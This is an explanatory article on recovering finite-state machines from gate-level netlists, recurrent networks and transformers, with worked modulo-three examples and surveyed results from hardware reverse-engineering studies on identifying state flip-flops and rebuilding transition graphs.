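# Recovering state machines from circuits, recurrent networks and transformers

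## What is a state machine, and what does it mean to recover one?

A finite-state machine (FSM) is a model of a system that is always in exactly one of finitely many states and changes state as it receives inputs. The next state depends only on the current state and input, so the current state contains everything about the past that can affect what happens next. For example, a coin unlocks a turnstile and a push locks it again, regardless of how many people passed through yesterday. Engineers normally write down such a machine first and then build a device that behaves like it. Recovering a state machine means starting with a device, without a description of its states, and trying to work them out from the device itself.

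Chip analysts look for the state machine that controls a circuit when they suspect a counterfeit or a malicious change and have no design files. Machine-learning researchers extract state machines from recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to explain the networks' decisions and find inputs that cause errors. More recently, they have searched for states inside transformers, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

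One definition of a state can serve for all of these devices because Rabin and Scott intended it to apply however a machine is built. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), they treated the machine as a black box whose wires, tubes and relays do not matter, provided that it has finitely many internal states. They counted only the states in which the machine is ready to read the next symbol, and ignored whatever it passes through between inputs. This means observing a circuit's state once per clock tick and a recurrent network's state once per input symbol. Rabin and Scott list early neural networks, the "nerve-nets" of McCulloch and Pitts, among the first versions of such a machine.

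### The definition

Fyrbiak, Wallat and colleagues, in *On the Difficulty of FSM-based Hardware Obfuscation* (2018), give the usual formal definition, which has six parts:

- a finite set of states Q
- an input alphabet Σ
- a transition function δ, which takes a state and an input and returns the next state
- an initial state q₀
- a finite set of output symbols
- an output function λ

The output function of a Moore machine depends only on the state, λ(q), while that of a Mealy machine also depends on the current input, λ(q, x). A turnstile that lights a red lamp whenever it is locked is a Moore machine. A turnstile that beeps when someone pushes the locked bar is a Mealy machine, because the beep depends on both the locked state and the push.

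A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is an FSM that reads a string and accepts or rejects it. It is a Moore machine with two possible outputs, usually specified by a set F of accepting states instead of λ. The automaton starts in q₀, applies δ once for each symbol, and accepts if it ends in a state in F. The strings it accepts form its language, and the regular languages are those that some DFA accepts. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) informally describes these as the languages that can be recognised with memory that does not grow with the length of the string.

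### A machine that counts modulo three

Tomita published a set of small regular languages in *Dynamic Construction Of Finite Automata From Examples Using Hill-Climbing* (1982), where he tested a program that adjusts an automaton step by step until it fits a set of example strings. Seven of these languages, the Tomita grammars, later became the standard benchmark for extracting automata from recurrent networks. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) attributes their popularity partly to the availability of the correct DFA for each language, which lets researchers check an extracted machine against it.

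The sixth grammar is the running example from here on. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) defines it as the set of all strings of 0s and 1s in which the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is divisible by three. A machine for this language has to track only the remainder when that difference is divided by three, so it needs three states, named R0, R1 and R2 after the remainders. Reading a 0 adds one to the remainder and reading a 1 subtracts one, wrapping around so that adding one to 2 gives 0 and subtracting one from 0 gives 2.

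| Present state | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Answer if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 (initial) | R1 | R2 | accept |
| R1 | R2 | R0 | reject |
| R2 | R0 | R1 | reject |

On the string 01101, the machine starts in R0 and moves through R1, R0, R2 and R0 to R2, so it rejects. This matches the count, since two 0s minus three 1s is −1. One more 0 would return the machine to R0, and it would accept. The language is a strict test despite the machine's small size, because every symbol changes the state. A reader who misses a single symbol has the wrong remainder from then on, unless a later mistake cancels the first.

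### Why there are three states

The table has three rows because there are three remainders, but other machines recognize the same language. For example, a counter modulo six that accepts on remainders 0 and 3 gives the same answer on every string but has six states. To say that the language itself has three states, we need a definition that does not depend on any particular machine.

Two input histories u and v are future-equivalent if, for every continuation w, the string uw is in the language exactly when vw is. An observer who sees only the later answers can't tell whether the history was u or v, so a machine for the language doesn't need to distinguish them.

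For the sixth Tomita grammar, this relation sorts all strings into exactly three classes, one for each remainder. If u and v have the same remainder, any continuation w changes both remainders by the same amount, so the machine accepts both uw and vw or rejects both. There are therefore at most three classes. They are also distinct. The empty continuation separates remainder 0 from the other two, since the machine accepts only strings with remainder 0. Appending a single 1 separates remainder 1 from remainder 2, because it changes remainder 1 to 0, which the machine accepts, and remainder 2 to 1, which it rejects.

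By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular if and only if future-equivalence has finitely many classes, and the number of classes is the number of states in the smallest DFA for the language. Rabin and Scott, who credit this version to Nerode, prove it by building the machine out of the classes. The states are the classes, the initial state is the class of the empty string, and the transition on symbol x goes from the class of u to the class of ux. This transition is well defined because appending the same symbol to two future-equivalent strings leaves them future-equivalent. The smallest DFA is unique apart from the names of its states. In the modulo-six counter, remainders 0 and 3 are future-equivalent, as are 1 and 4, and 2 and 5. Merging each pair gives the three-state table.

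The theorem also shows when no finite machine exists. Consider the language of strings with equally many 0s and 1s, which replaces the divisibility by three condition with equality. A string of five 0s and a string of six 0s belong to different classes, because appending five 1s puts the first in the language but not the second. The same argument separates any two different numbers of 0s, so there are infinitely many classes and no DFA accepts the language.

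### Where a circuit keeps its state

Chip analysts work from a gate-level netlist, a list of a circuit's logic gates and flip-flops and the wires between them. To get one from a finished chip, they remove the packaging, strip and photograph the chip layer by layer, and use software to trace the gates and connections. *Highway to HAL* (Wallat, Albartus and colleagues, 2019), which presents an open-source tool for analysing netlists, points out that a netlist has no meaningful labels, module boundaries or hierarchy, and may contain billions of gates.

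Most of these gates are combinational, meaning that their output is a Boolean function of their present input alone. A flip-flop stores one bit and replaces it at each clock tick. An FSM in hardware therefore has a state register (a group of flip-flops that hold the current state), next-state logic that computes the register's next contents, and output logic. Other flip-flops on the same chip hold data or count events, and distinguishing them from the state register requires a separate analysis.

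The three-state machine needs two flip-flops. Let the bit pattern 00 stand for R0, 01 for R1 and 10 for R2, and call the left bit a, the right bit b and the input x. The following next-state logic reproduces the transition table:

- the next a is 1 if x = 0 and b = 1, or if x = 1 and a = b = 0
- the next b is 1 if x = 0 and a = b = 0, or if x = 1 and a = 1

The output logic accepts when both bits are 0. Two flip-flops can hold four patterns, but if the circuit starts at 00, it never reaches 11, whatever the input. The netlist does not list the reachable patterns, so an analyst finds them by following the transitions from the initial state.

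This is the binary encoding, which for n states takes log₂ n flip-flops, rounded up. One-hot encoding uses one flip-flop for each state and sets exactly one of them to 1, so that R0, R1 and R2 become 001, 010 and 100. The other five of the eight patterns never occur. One-hot encoding makes the logic simpler. For example, the flip-flop for R1 turns on if the one for R0 was on and the input is 0, or if the one for R2 was on and the input is 1. Fyrbiak and colleagues also describe Gray encoding, which uses as few flip-flops as binary and lets consecutive states differ in one bit, to save power and avoid glitches. (This is impossible at every step of a three-state cycle, because changing one bit at a time leads back to the start only after an even number of changes.) The same abstract machine can thus be built as quite different circuits, and an analyst hopes to recover the transition table they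 share.

### Where a neural network could keep it

A recurrent neural network (RNN) carries a vector of real numbers, its hidden state, from one input symbol to the next. In the simplest form, which Merrill and Tsilivis use, the update is

vₜ₊₁ = tanh(W vₜ + U xₜ₊₁)

where vₜ is the hidden state after t symbols, xₜ₊₁ is a vector that represents the next symbol, and training sets the numbers in the matrices W and U. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range between −1 and 1. A classifier reads the hidden state and accepts or rejects the string so far. This has the form of a transition function followed by an output function, and there is no doubt about where the memory sits. The difficulty is the number of possible states. As Weiss and colleagues remark, such a network is a deterministic state machine, though possibly an infinite one. The strings 0 and 010 both have remainder 1,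 yet a trained network will usually hold a somewhat different vector after each. In the experiments of Merrill and Tsilivis the vector had 100 entries, where the circuit gets by with two bits.

A transformer has no such vector to pass on. It turns each input token into a vector and passes the vectors at all positions through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a small feedforward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received instead of overwriting it, so researchers call the running sum at a position the residual stream (*The Transformer Cookbook*, 2025). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the stream at any layer as the input embedding plus everything that earlier components have added to it.

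A transformer has no single designated place for the state. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, stress that a transformer keeps its whole input history available and can postpone deciding what matters, whereas an RNN has to condense the history as it arrives. Information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so if it computes each state from the previous one, each new state must lie in a later layer, and a long enough input will use up all the layers. A model can get around this by writing intermediate results into its output text and reading them back. Some update rules also allow a shortcut, in which a single function of all the inputs replaces the chain of updates. The modulo-three machine allows this because the order of the symbols does not affect the remainder. A network could count the 0s and the 1s, subtract one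 count from the other, and take the remainder without stepping from state to state.

### The condition for recovery

All of these systems have a concrete configuration at each step, which may be the contents of a circuit's flip-flops, an RNN's hidden state, or the full set of vectors that a transformer has computed so far. Write s for a configuration and next(s, x) for the one that follows on input x. To recover a state machine is to give its states and transitions together with a state map h, a function that assigns one abstract state to each configuration. The map has to send the initial configuration to q₀, and for every reachable configuration s and every input x it has to satisfy

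h(next(s, x)) = δ(h(s), x)

The system's output in s must also match the machine's output in h(s), or, for a Mealy machine, its output for h(s) and x.

The equation compares two methods of finding the next abstract state. The first is to let the real system take a step and then look up the abstract state. The second is to look up the abstract state first and then take the step in the table. Suppose the two-flip-flop circuit holds 01 and reads a 0. With the first method, the logic produces 10, which h maps to R2. With the second, h maps 01 to R1, and the table leads from R1 to R2. If the methods agree at every step, they agree for input strings of any length, and so do the outputs.

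The state map only has to cover reachable configurations because a circuit can implement the machine perfectly and still have no map that covers every pattern. With the logic above, the circuit would go from the unused pattern 11 to 10 on input 0 and to 01 on input 1. No value of h(11) fits both transitions, because the first requires R1, the only state that leads to R2 on a 0, and the second requires R2, the only state that leads to R1 on a 1.

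Several configurations may share one abstract state. In an RNN, the state map divides the space of hidden states into regions, and the condition holds if, for each symbol, all reachable vectors in a region move to the same next region. Much of the work on RNNs concerns how to draw these regions.

The condition is weak if it requires only that some state map exist. If a deterministic system gives the right answer on every string, the smallest DFA for its behaviour always has a state map. Two histories that lead to the same configuration must have the same future, so h can send that configuration to their shared future-equivalence class. For a transformer, such a map may reveal nothing about the network, because the configuration includes the entire input and h could count the 0s and 1s itself without using anything the network computed. A claim to have recovered a machine is more informative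 when the analyst specifies a particular map, preferably a simple one, and checks it against the system's internal workings as well as its answers.

The hard part of recovering a state machine depends on the system. A netlist has exact bits, but nothing in it marks which ones hold the control state. An RNN stores its memory in a known place, but as continuous values that someone must group into states. For transformers, it is an open question where the state is and whether the network computes a state step by step.

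## How can you tell which flip-flops in a netlist hold the control state?

The modulo-three circuit has only two flip-flops and both hold state, so no search is needed. On a real chip, the state flip-flops would be among thousands of others. Dutta Chowdhury, Yang and Nuzzo (2021), in *ReIGNN*, count 2,994 flip-flops in a circuit for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), of which only 15 hold the control state and the rest hold data. An analyst can't treat all of them as one large state register, because even 100 independent flip-flops have more than 10³⁰ joint states.

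*Hardware Honeypot* (Brunner, Lee and colleagues, 2023) divides the recovery of an FSM into three steps: finding the state flip-flops, finding the gates that determine their next values, and working out the transitions. Exact methods exist for the last two steps, provided that the analyst starts with the right flip-flops and the right reset state. The first step has only heuristics, which usually work but can fail. Some use the wiring, since state flip-flops feed back into one another and control other parts of the circuit. Others compare the logic feeding each flip-flop, since the logic feeding a state flip-flop tends to be unlike the logic feeding any other flip-flop.

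### Following the wires

The oldest rule uses feedback. An FSM's next state depends on its present state, so there must be a path from a state flip-flop's output through gates back to its own input. In 2001, McElvain patented a method that uses this rule. According to Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, the rule is inaccurate on its own because many data flip-flops have feedback too. For example, a data flip-flop may hold its value by copying its output back to its input until a load signal arrives. In 2010, Shi and colleagues therefore added the requirement that a state flip-flop must also affect a control signal, such as the select line of a multiplexer (a switch that passes on one of several inputs) or the enable input that controls when other flip-flops load.

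Fyrbiak and colleagues extended these ideas into an algorithm with five tests. It treats the netlist as a directed graph, with gates and flip-flops as nodes and wires as arrows. It outputs a list of flip-flop groups, each of which may form a state register.

The algorithm first groups flip-flops that share a clock, an enable signal and a set or reset signal, because the bits of a state register normally have these in common.

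The algorithm then looks for strongly connected components, parts of the graph in which a path leads from every node to every other. State flip-flops and their next-state logic should form such a component, because each state bit can affect all the others, at least after a few clock ticks. The algorithm drops any flip-flop that is not in a component of more than two nodes, and splits any group whose flip-flops lie in different components.

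A path within a component may run through other flip-flops and take several ticks. The feedback test is stricter. It requires a path from the flip-flop back to itself through combinational gates alone, so that its present value can affect its value on the next tick. The algorithm removes flip-flops without such a path from the group. It also collects the next-state logic by taking the gates on the feedback paths and tracing their inputs backwards until it reaches a flip-flop or an input of the whole design.

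The next test measures mutual influence. For each flip-flop r in a group R, the algorithm finds the set Iᵣ of flip-flops that r influences and the set Dᵣ of flip-flops on which r depends, and counts those that are in both sets. It removes r if the count is one or zero, and it rejects any group that has only one flip-flop. Each remaining group gets a score, and the published values fit the formula

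score = Σ |Iᵣ ∩ Dᵣ| / |R|²

where the sum runs over all flip-flops in the group. A score of 1 means that every flip-flop influences and depends on every member of the group, including itself.

Finally, a state register should control something outside its own feedback loop. Shi and colleagues looked for wires that lead to multiplexers. This does not work on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user configures after manufacture, because small lookup tables replace individual gates. Fyrbiak and colleagues instead reduce the output logic to a short Boolean formula and measure what share of its clauses each flip-flop's signal affects. Their algorithm discards a group of flip-flops if none of its signals affects any clause.

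They tried the algorithm on the AES circuit, on a circuit for the hash function SHA-3, and on a simple serial interface called a UART. They had first added extra states to deter copying, so the FSMs are larger than in the plain designs. On a laptop the search took about 2 minutes for AES, 24 minutes for SHA-3 and 17 seconds for the UART. It returned nine candidates:

| Design | Flip-flops | Control score | Mutual-influence score | What the candidate was |
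|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 32 | 0.971 | 0.625 | shift register |
| AES | 8 | 0.519 | 0.625 | FSM (6 flip-flops) and a separate pair |
| SHA-3 | 128 | 0.803 | 0.016 | part of the datapath |
| SHA-3 | 6 | 0.408 | 1.000 | FSM |
| UART | 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | FSM with the added states |
| UART | 16 | 0.500 | 0.445 | transmitter FSM (2), clock divider (8), countdown counter (6) |
| UART | 4 | 0.400 | 1.000 | counter |
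| UART | 17 | 0.785 | 0.495 | receiver FSM (3), clock divider (8), countdown counter (6) |
| UART | 5 | 0.698 | 0.520 | logic that tracks whether the data queues are full or empty |

No cut-off on either score separates the FSMs from everything else. The AES shift register has a higher control score than the FSM and the same influence score, and an ordinary 4-bit counter has the highest possible influence score. Fyrbiak and colleagues recognised the shift register from the algorithm's detailed output. Each of its flip-flops fed only four gates, which is unlikely for signals that control a complex datapath, and no group of the flip-flops was mutually dependent.

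The detailed output also shows why the AES candidate with the FSM scored only 0.625. Its eight flip-flops form two groups, one of six and one of two. The flip-flops within each group all influence one another, but there is no mutual influence between the groups, so the score is (6 × 6 + 2 × 2)/64 = 0.625. The researchers were looking for a machine with far more than four states, the most that two flip-flops can encode, so they set the smaller group aside.

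In SHA-3, the influence score separates the candidates. A flip-flop stays in a group only if its count is at least two, so the lowest possible score for a group of 128 is 2/128, or about 0.016. The datapath candidate barely passed. Any pair that passes must score 2/2, or 1.0, so the score can't distinguish between candidates with two flip-flops.

Counters are harder to exclude because they are formally state machines. Fyrbiak and colleagues first work out the transitions, then separate counters from the control state by looking for runs of states that the circuit passes through regardless of its inputs.

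### The tests on two small machines

Applying the five tests to machines small enough to check by hand makes the tests' assumptions easier to see. The calculations below follow the published rules but do not come from the paper.

The modulo-three machine passes the tests in its binary encoding. Its flip-flops a and b share a clock and a reset. The formulas for the next a and the next b each contain both a and b, so the two flip-flops and their gates form one strongly connected component, each flip-flop has combinational feedback, and the influence score is (2 + 2)/4 = 1. The output logic accepts when both bits are 0. This condition is a single clause containing both signals, so the control score is also 1.

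The feedback test fails on the one-hot version of the same machine, where it removes all three state flip-flops. Every symbol takes this machine to a different state, so no flip-flop's next value depends on its own previous value. A signal can return to a flip-flop only by passing through another one. Many practical controllers would avoid this problem because they have states in which they wait, and a one-hot flip-flop for a waiting state has to feed itself. Fyrbiak and colleagues used only binary encoding in their experiments, so their results do not show how often the problem arises.

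Another small machine fails in any of the usual encodings. The fifth Tomita grammar is the set of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. An obvious circuit for it has one flip-flop, p, that toggles on every 0 and another, q, that toggles on every 1:

- next p = p XOR (x = 0)
- next q = q XOR (x = 1)

The circuit accepts when p and q are both 0. It can reach all four patterns, and no two are future-equivalent, because a different continuation returns each to acceptance. The circuit is therefore a four-state machine, but p and q never affect each other. They lie in different strongly connected components, so the algorithm separates them, rejects each for being a single flip-flop, and never lists the four-state machine as a candidate.

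A different two-bit encoding would not help. Each bit splits the four states into two pairs, and there are only three ways to split them: by the parity of the 0s, by the parity of the 1s, or by whether the two parities agree. A bit for agreement toggles on every symbol, since each symbol changes exactly one parity. In any two-bit encoding, the next value of each bit therefore depends only on its own present value and the input. One-hot encoding fails the feedback test, as it did for the modulo-three machine, because every symbol changes the state.

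### Where one machine ends and another begins

Whether the algorithm is wrong to split p from q depends on what counts as one machine. Brunner (2024), in *New Perspectives on Sequential Reverse Engineering and Obfuscation*, shows that the standard definitions of Moore and Mealy machines do not settle this. She classes two sets of state flip-flops as independent if no path connects them, partly independent if paths run in one direction only, and dependent if paths run in both directions.

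The flip-flops p and q are independent. Brunner considers it more reasonable to describe such a circuit as two machines, each taking the other's state as an additional input. On this view, the algorithm correctly separates p and q, and its only mistake is discarding the resulting one-bit machines. An analyst who kept them could still combine them into the four-state machine.

Whether partly independent sets of flip-flops count as one state machine or several depends on how closely connected the analyst requires them to be. Brunner calls a state flip-flop strong if it has feedback and both influences and depends on every other state flip-flop in its machine. A weak one also has feedback, but needs only one of those two relations with each of the others. Suppose a counter signals a controller when to advance, and the controller never affects the counter. The analyst can describe the two as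 one machine if weak state flip-flops are allowed, but must describe them as two if every state flip-flop has to be strong.

Even when every flip-flop depends on every other, the analyst can leave some out of the state and treat their values as inputs to the remaining machine, and the result still fits the definition. A netlist therefore does not determine a unique state register. Brunner aims for what she calls a human-readable state machine, which reproduces the designer's original FSM without much extra information. This is a sensible goal for someone who wants to understand a chip, but an analyst can only infer from the circuit what the designer intended.

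Control and data flip-flops are especially hard to separate when they form a loop. For example, a controller starts a countdown, and the counter signals back when it reaches zero. Paths run both ways, so the counter and the controller belong to the same strongly connected component. With enough such loops, one component can contain the control state and most of the datapath. In *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware Security* (2016), Meade, Jin and colleagues point out that if all flip-flops lie in one component, testing for membership cannot identify any of them as data.

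In the UART, for example, the analysis grouped the transmitter's two state flip-flops into a candidate of 16 flip-flops, along with a clock divider and a countdown counter. Fyrbiak and colleagues could pick out the two because all 16 depended on them. Another approach is to restrict which paths count. Brunner defines one class of path that contains only combinational gates, a broader class that may also pass through state flip-flops, and a generic class that may pass through any flip-flop. A component built using generic paths can include far more of the datapath than one built using only combinational paths.

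This work may take longer on real designs than it does on benchmark circuits. *Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (2023) describes reverse engineering Maggie, a signal-processing design on an FPGA. The researchers recovered the netlist using a known method and open-source tools, but analysing it took months. They searched for repeating structures, then automated the detection, and needed a signal-processing expert to understand the algorithm. They generally got better results on designs like Maggie than on processors, presumably because signal-processing designs have more structured control and data paths.

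### Comparing the logic in front of each flip-flop

When a circuit loads or adds 32-bit numbers, each of the 32 flip-flops in the datapath receives its value from much the same arrangement of gates. The flip-flops of a state register usually have less in common, because each one depends on the particular conditions for entering particular states. Meade and colleagues used this difference to develop RELIC, a method that looks for flip-flops whose input logic is unlike that of any other flip-flop.

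RELIC first simplifies the netlist so that equivalent logic is more likely to have the same shape. It replaces XOR gates with AND gates, OR gates and inverters, and merges neighbouring gates where this does not change the function. It then compares the logic in front of every pair of flip-flops, working backwards from their inputs:

1. If two nodes are of different types, such as an AND and an OR, their similarity is 0.
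2. If they are of the same type, RELIC compares each input of one node with each input of the other by the same procedure, and links those whose similarity reaches a threshold T1.
3. It selects as many links as possible without using any input twice, and divides their number by the number of inputs of the larger node.

For instance, if a gate has two inputs that match two of the three inputs of another gate, the similarity is 2/3. The procedure would never end on a circuit with feedback, so it stops at a fixed depth, where it compares only the numbers of inputs. Two flip-flops are look-alikes if their similarity exceeds a second threshold, T2. RELIC classifies a flip-flop as data if it has more than T3 look-alikes, and as potential control state otherwise. Meade and colleagues normally set T3 to zero, so one look-alike is enough to classify a flip-flop as data.

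Meade and colleagues report that RELIC found all the control flip-flops in their test designs, though with varying numbers of false alarms. Its accuracy was 100% on an AES circuit with 3,968 flip-flops, which took 4 minutes, and 95.3% on an RSA encryption circuit with 555, which took 3 seconds. On an 8051 microprocessor with 578 flip-flops, it reached 89.1% in 10 seconds, after they had reduced the search depth and raised a threshold to suit the design. Its accuracy was lowest, at 79.6%, on a serial interface with 59 flip-flops, where it marked about a third of them as potential state when only a tenth were. They think this happened because the interface consists of two independent modules, and accidental resemblances between them obscured the real ones.

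The method assumes that control logic is irregular, which is not always true. In the one-hot modulo-three machine, all three flip-flops have the same arrangement of input logic because the three remainders differ only in which one the machine starts from and which one it accepts. With T3 set to zero, RELIC would classify the entire state register as data.

Comparing shapes can also fail because different arrangements of gates can compute the same function, and the simplification step removes only some of these differences. RELIC-FUN, a variant from 2020, compares Boolean functions instead. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues explain that it builds on earlier work that searched netlists for bit-slices, small functions with one output that recur for each bit of a word. The earlier work used the repeated functions to assemble data words, whereas RELIC-FUN looks for flip-flops whose input functions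 differ from the rest. This makes the comparison less sensitive to how a synthesis tool arranged the gates, but it would not help with the one-hot machine, where the functions match as well as the shapes.

Choosing the thresholds is a greater practical difficulty. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues ran RELIC with three settings from the literature on ten designs, each synthesised in four versions. With one-hot encoding, RELIC found between 24% and 88% of the state flip-flops on average, depending on the setting. On the AES circuit, it found none with two of the three settings. An analyst with an unknown chip cannot tune the thresholds to give the right result, because that requires already knowing which flip-flops hold the state.

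### Trained classifiers

ReIGNN, which Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues developed to avoid this tuning, learns to tell state flip-flops from data flip-flops using designs whose source code is available. It uses a graph neural network, which builds a description of each node in a graph by repeatedly combining it with its neighbours' descriptions. Each gate and flip-flop starts with 26 numbers describing its type, how many wires enter and leave it, what kinds of gates surround it and how central it is in the graph. State flip-flops send signals all over the design, so they should score highly on one measure of centrality, how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others.

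After the network has labelled the flip-flops, ReIGNN checks the wiring and changes a label from state to data if the flip-flop has no feedback or is not in a strongly connected component. On a small controller called fsm, this raised balanced accuracy from 63% to 95.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on state flip-flops and the accuracy on data flip-flops. It is a better measure than plain accuracy here because labelling every flip-flop in the AES circuit as data would give a plain accuracy above 99%.

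Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues tested ReIGNN on each of their ten designs after training it on the others. It found 96.3% of the state flip-flops in the one-hot versions and 99.4% in the binary versions, with balanced accuracies of 94.7% and 97.9%. Training took 8,500 seconds on average, but classifying a new design took about one second. The UART was again an exception, with a balanced accuracy of 74.57% in its one-hot versions. ReIGNN labelled the UART's counter flip-flops as state, and the wiring check could not correct this because those flip-flops had feedback and belonged to a component.

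*RELIC-GNN* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph neural network that needs no labelled examples. The method extracts the logic feeding each flip-flop, up to six gates deep, and trains the network to compress this small graph into a single number and reconstruct the graph from it. Flip-flops with nearly the same number form a group, and the method classifies groups of fewer than four as state, because the narrowest datapath in a typical chip is four bits wide. This rule would correctly classify the three similar flip-flops in the one-hot modulo-three machine as state, but it would mistake the four in a one-hot version of the parity machine for data.

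On 19 designs, RELIC-GNN found every state flip-flop, but its precision (the share of the flip-flops it marks as state that really are) averaged 30.49%. The largest design, a circuit for digital signatures, had 113,432 flip-flops, ten of which held control state. RELIC-GNN took up to 16 hours on it, while the two older methods that Pan and colleagues tried had not finished after 24. Its precision on this design was 0.58%, so it marked about 1,700 flip-flops to find the ten. That narrows the search usefully, but an analyst would still have most of the work left to do.

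Pan and colleagues could not obtain the original programs for two older methods, ReIGNN and fastRELIC, so they wrote their own versions. fastRELIC saves time by comparing each flip-flop with one representative of each group of similar flip-flops. Pan and colleagues and Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues both include an AES circuit from the same public collection, so their results can be compared. The precision figures for Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues are calculated from the false-positive counts they report for the one-hot versions.

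| Study | Method | State flip-flops found in AES | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues | RELIC, best of three settings | 80–100% | 14–21% |
| Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues | ReIGNN | 93–100% | 56–63% |
| Pan and colleagues | fastRELIC, own version | 100% | 6% |
| Pan and colleagues | ReIGNN, own version | 100% | 3% |
| Pan and colleagues | RELIC-GNN | 100% | 23% |

In the original study, more than half of the flip-flops that ReIGNN marked were state flip-flops, compared with 3% in the later study. RELIC also missed every state flip-flop in the earlier study with thresholds of 0.7, 0.5 and 5, while fastRELIC found all of them in the later one with 0.7, 0.5 and 4. The studies used different cell libraries and training designs, and a rewritten program may differ from the original in ways that affect the results, so it is unclear what caused the differences. The later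 study's results also contain an error. For its smallest design, it reports 100% for both recall (the share of state flip-flops found) and precision, which would make accuracy 100%, but the reported accuracy is 71.43%.

### Decoy state machines

All of these methods rely on features that state flip-flops usually have, and a designer can deliberately add or remove such features. Brunner and colleagues added a decoy FSM, which they call a honeypot, and changed the real FSM so that the methods were less likely to find it. The decoy uses the design's own clock, reset and inputs, and has all the feedback and mutual influence that the wiring tests require. Its outputs appear to control something but do not affect the rest of the design.

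The changes to the real FSM do not alter its behaviour. The researchers countered RELIC by copying each state bit several times, up to 31 times in some designs, so that every state flip-flop resembled others. They countered the wiring tests by removing the combinational feedback from one state flip-flop. This is possible in any one-hot machine because a flip-flop is 1 exactly when all the others are 0, so the logic can use their values instead of its own. The one-hot modulo-three machine already has no such feedback.

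Brunner and colleagues tested the copied bits against a version of RELIC that ranks flip-flops by how likely they are to hold state, then selects the strongly connected component containing the top one. In all six designs, a flip-flop from the decoy's component ranked above every flip-flop in the real FSM's component. They tested the missing feedback against Fyrbiak and colleagues' algorithm, on four designs in which it had previously found every state flip-flop. This time it found all of the decoy's flip-flops but none of the seven real ones in a memory interface, and seven of the eight real ones in a hash circuit. Seven of eight is still a failure because the transitions an analyst computes from an incomplete state register are wrong.

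This protection increased circuit area by an average of 51% in the designs with copied bits and 8% in those with missing feedback. The experiments also assume an attacker who has the netlist and these tools but no realistic inputs for simulating the design. In simulation, an analyst could force the decoy's flip-flops to other values and see that the rest of the circuit behaved as before, whereas disturbing the real state register should change what the circuit does next.

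### Can other researchers reproduce the results?

The conflicting figures for ReIGNN are part of a wider problem with reproducibility. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 peer-reviewed papers on hardware reverse engineering, including 77 on netlist analysis. They found 30 published artifacts, such as tools, chip images and scripts, but could reproduce the key results with only seven of them, which is 4% of the papers reviewed.

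Two research assistants experienced in the field did the checks, and spent at least six hours on an artifact before concluding that it did not work or did not reproduce the results. Every tool they could obtain ran. The failures came from missing materials, including datasets, scoring programs and the correct answers to compare the output with. The reviewers did not contact the original researchers, but they argue that this could not have solved the problems.

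A result that others cannot reproduce may still be correct, and the review's count does not cover the decoy experiments because the review excludes research on obfuscation. But missing answers are a particular problem for methods that identify state flip-flops, because researchers usually check a method's output against the true state register, which they take from the design's source code. A group with neither the same netlist nor the same list of state flip-flops cannot tell whether a different score is due to the method or to the test.

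## How is the state-transition graph rebuilt, and when is it exact?

Once an analyst has chosen the state flip-flops, they can calculate the transitions from every state without running the chip, because the gates in front of each flip-flop define its next value as a Boolean function of the register's current contents and some inputs.

Fyrbiak and colleagues do this with a breadth-first search, which covers all the states one step from the start before it moves on to those two steps away:

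1. Put the reset state, the pattern that the register holds after a reset, in a queue.
2. Take the next state from the queue and evaluate the next-state logic for every combination of input values.
3. Record each result as an arrow from the present state to the next one, labelled with the input.
4. Add any state that has not appeared before to the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

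The binary version of the modulo-three circuit is small enough to search by hand. With state bits a and b and input x, its next-state functions are:

- next a = (NOT x AND b) OR (x AND NOT a AND NOT b)
- next b = (NOT x AND NOT a AND NOT b) OR (x AND a)

The search starts from 00 and makes six evaluations:

| Present state (ab) | Input x | Next a | Next b | Next state | New? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
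| 00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 01 | yes |
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | yes |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | no |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 00 | no |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 | no |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 01 | no |

The queue is now empty. The search has found three states and never visited 11, because no arrow leads there. Renaming 00, 01 and 10 as R0, R1 and R2 gives the original transition table. Evaluating the output logic in each state shows that the machine accepts only in R0.

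### What the search costs

The search takes each reachable state from the queue once and tries every input combination on it. With i input bits there are 2ⁱ combinations, so the search makes |S| · 2ⁱ evaluations for a machine with |S| reachable states. For the modulo-three circuit, that is 3 × 2 = 6 evaluations.

Fyrbiak and colleagues timed the search on a laptop, using the three designs they had added states to. The evaluation counts below are upper limits, calculated by assuming that the circuit can reach all 64 patterns of its six flip-flops.

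| Design | State flip-flops | Input bits | Evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UART | 6 | 8 | 2¹⁴ | about 2 seconds |
| AES | 6 | 16 | 2²² | about 5 minutes |
| SHA-3 | 6 | 19 | 2²⁵ | about 27 minutes |

All three registers are the same size, so the differences come mainly from the inputs. Each additional input bit doubles the work. Fyrbiak and colleagues suggest that brute force may stop being practical on a standard computer at around 2⁴⁰ evaluations, which would take about 20 months at the speed of the SHA-3 search. Choosing the wrong flip-flops can make the search impossible as well as misleading. The datapath candidate in SHA-3 had 2,573 input signals, so finding the transitions from just one of its states would take 2²⁵⁷³ evaluations.

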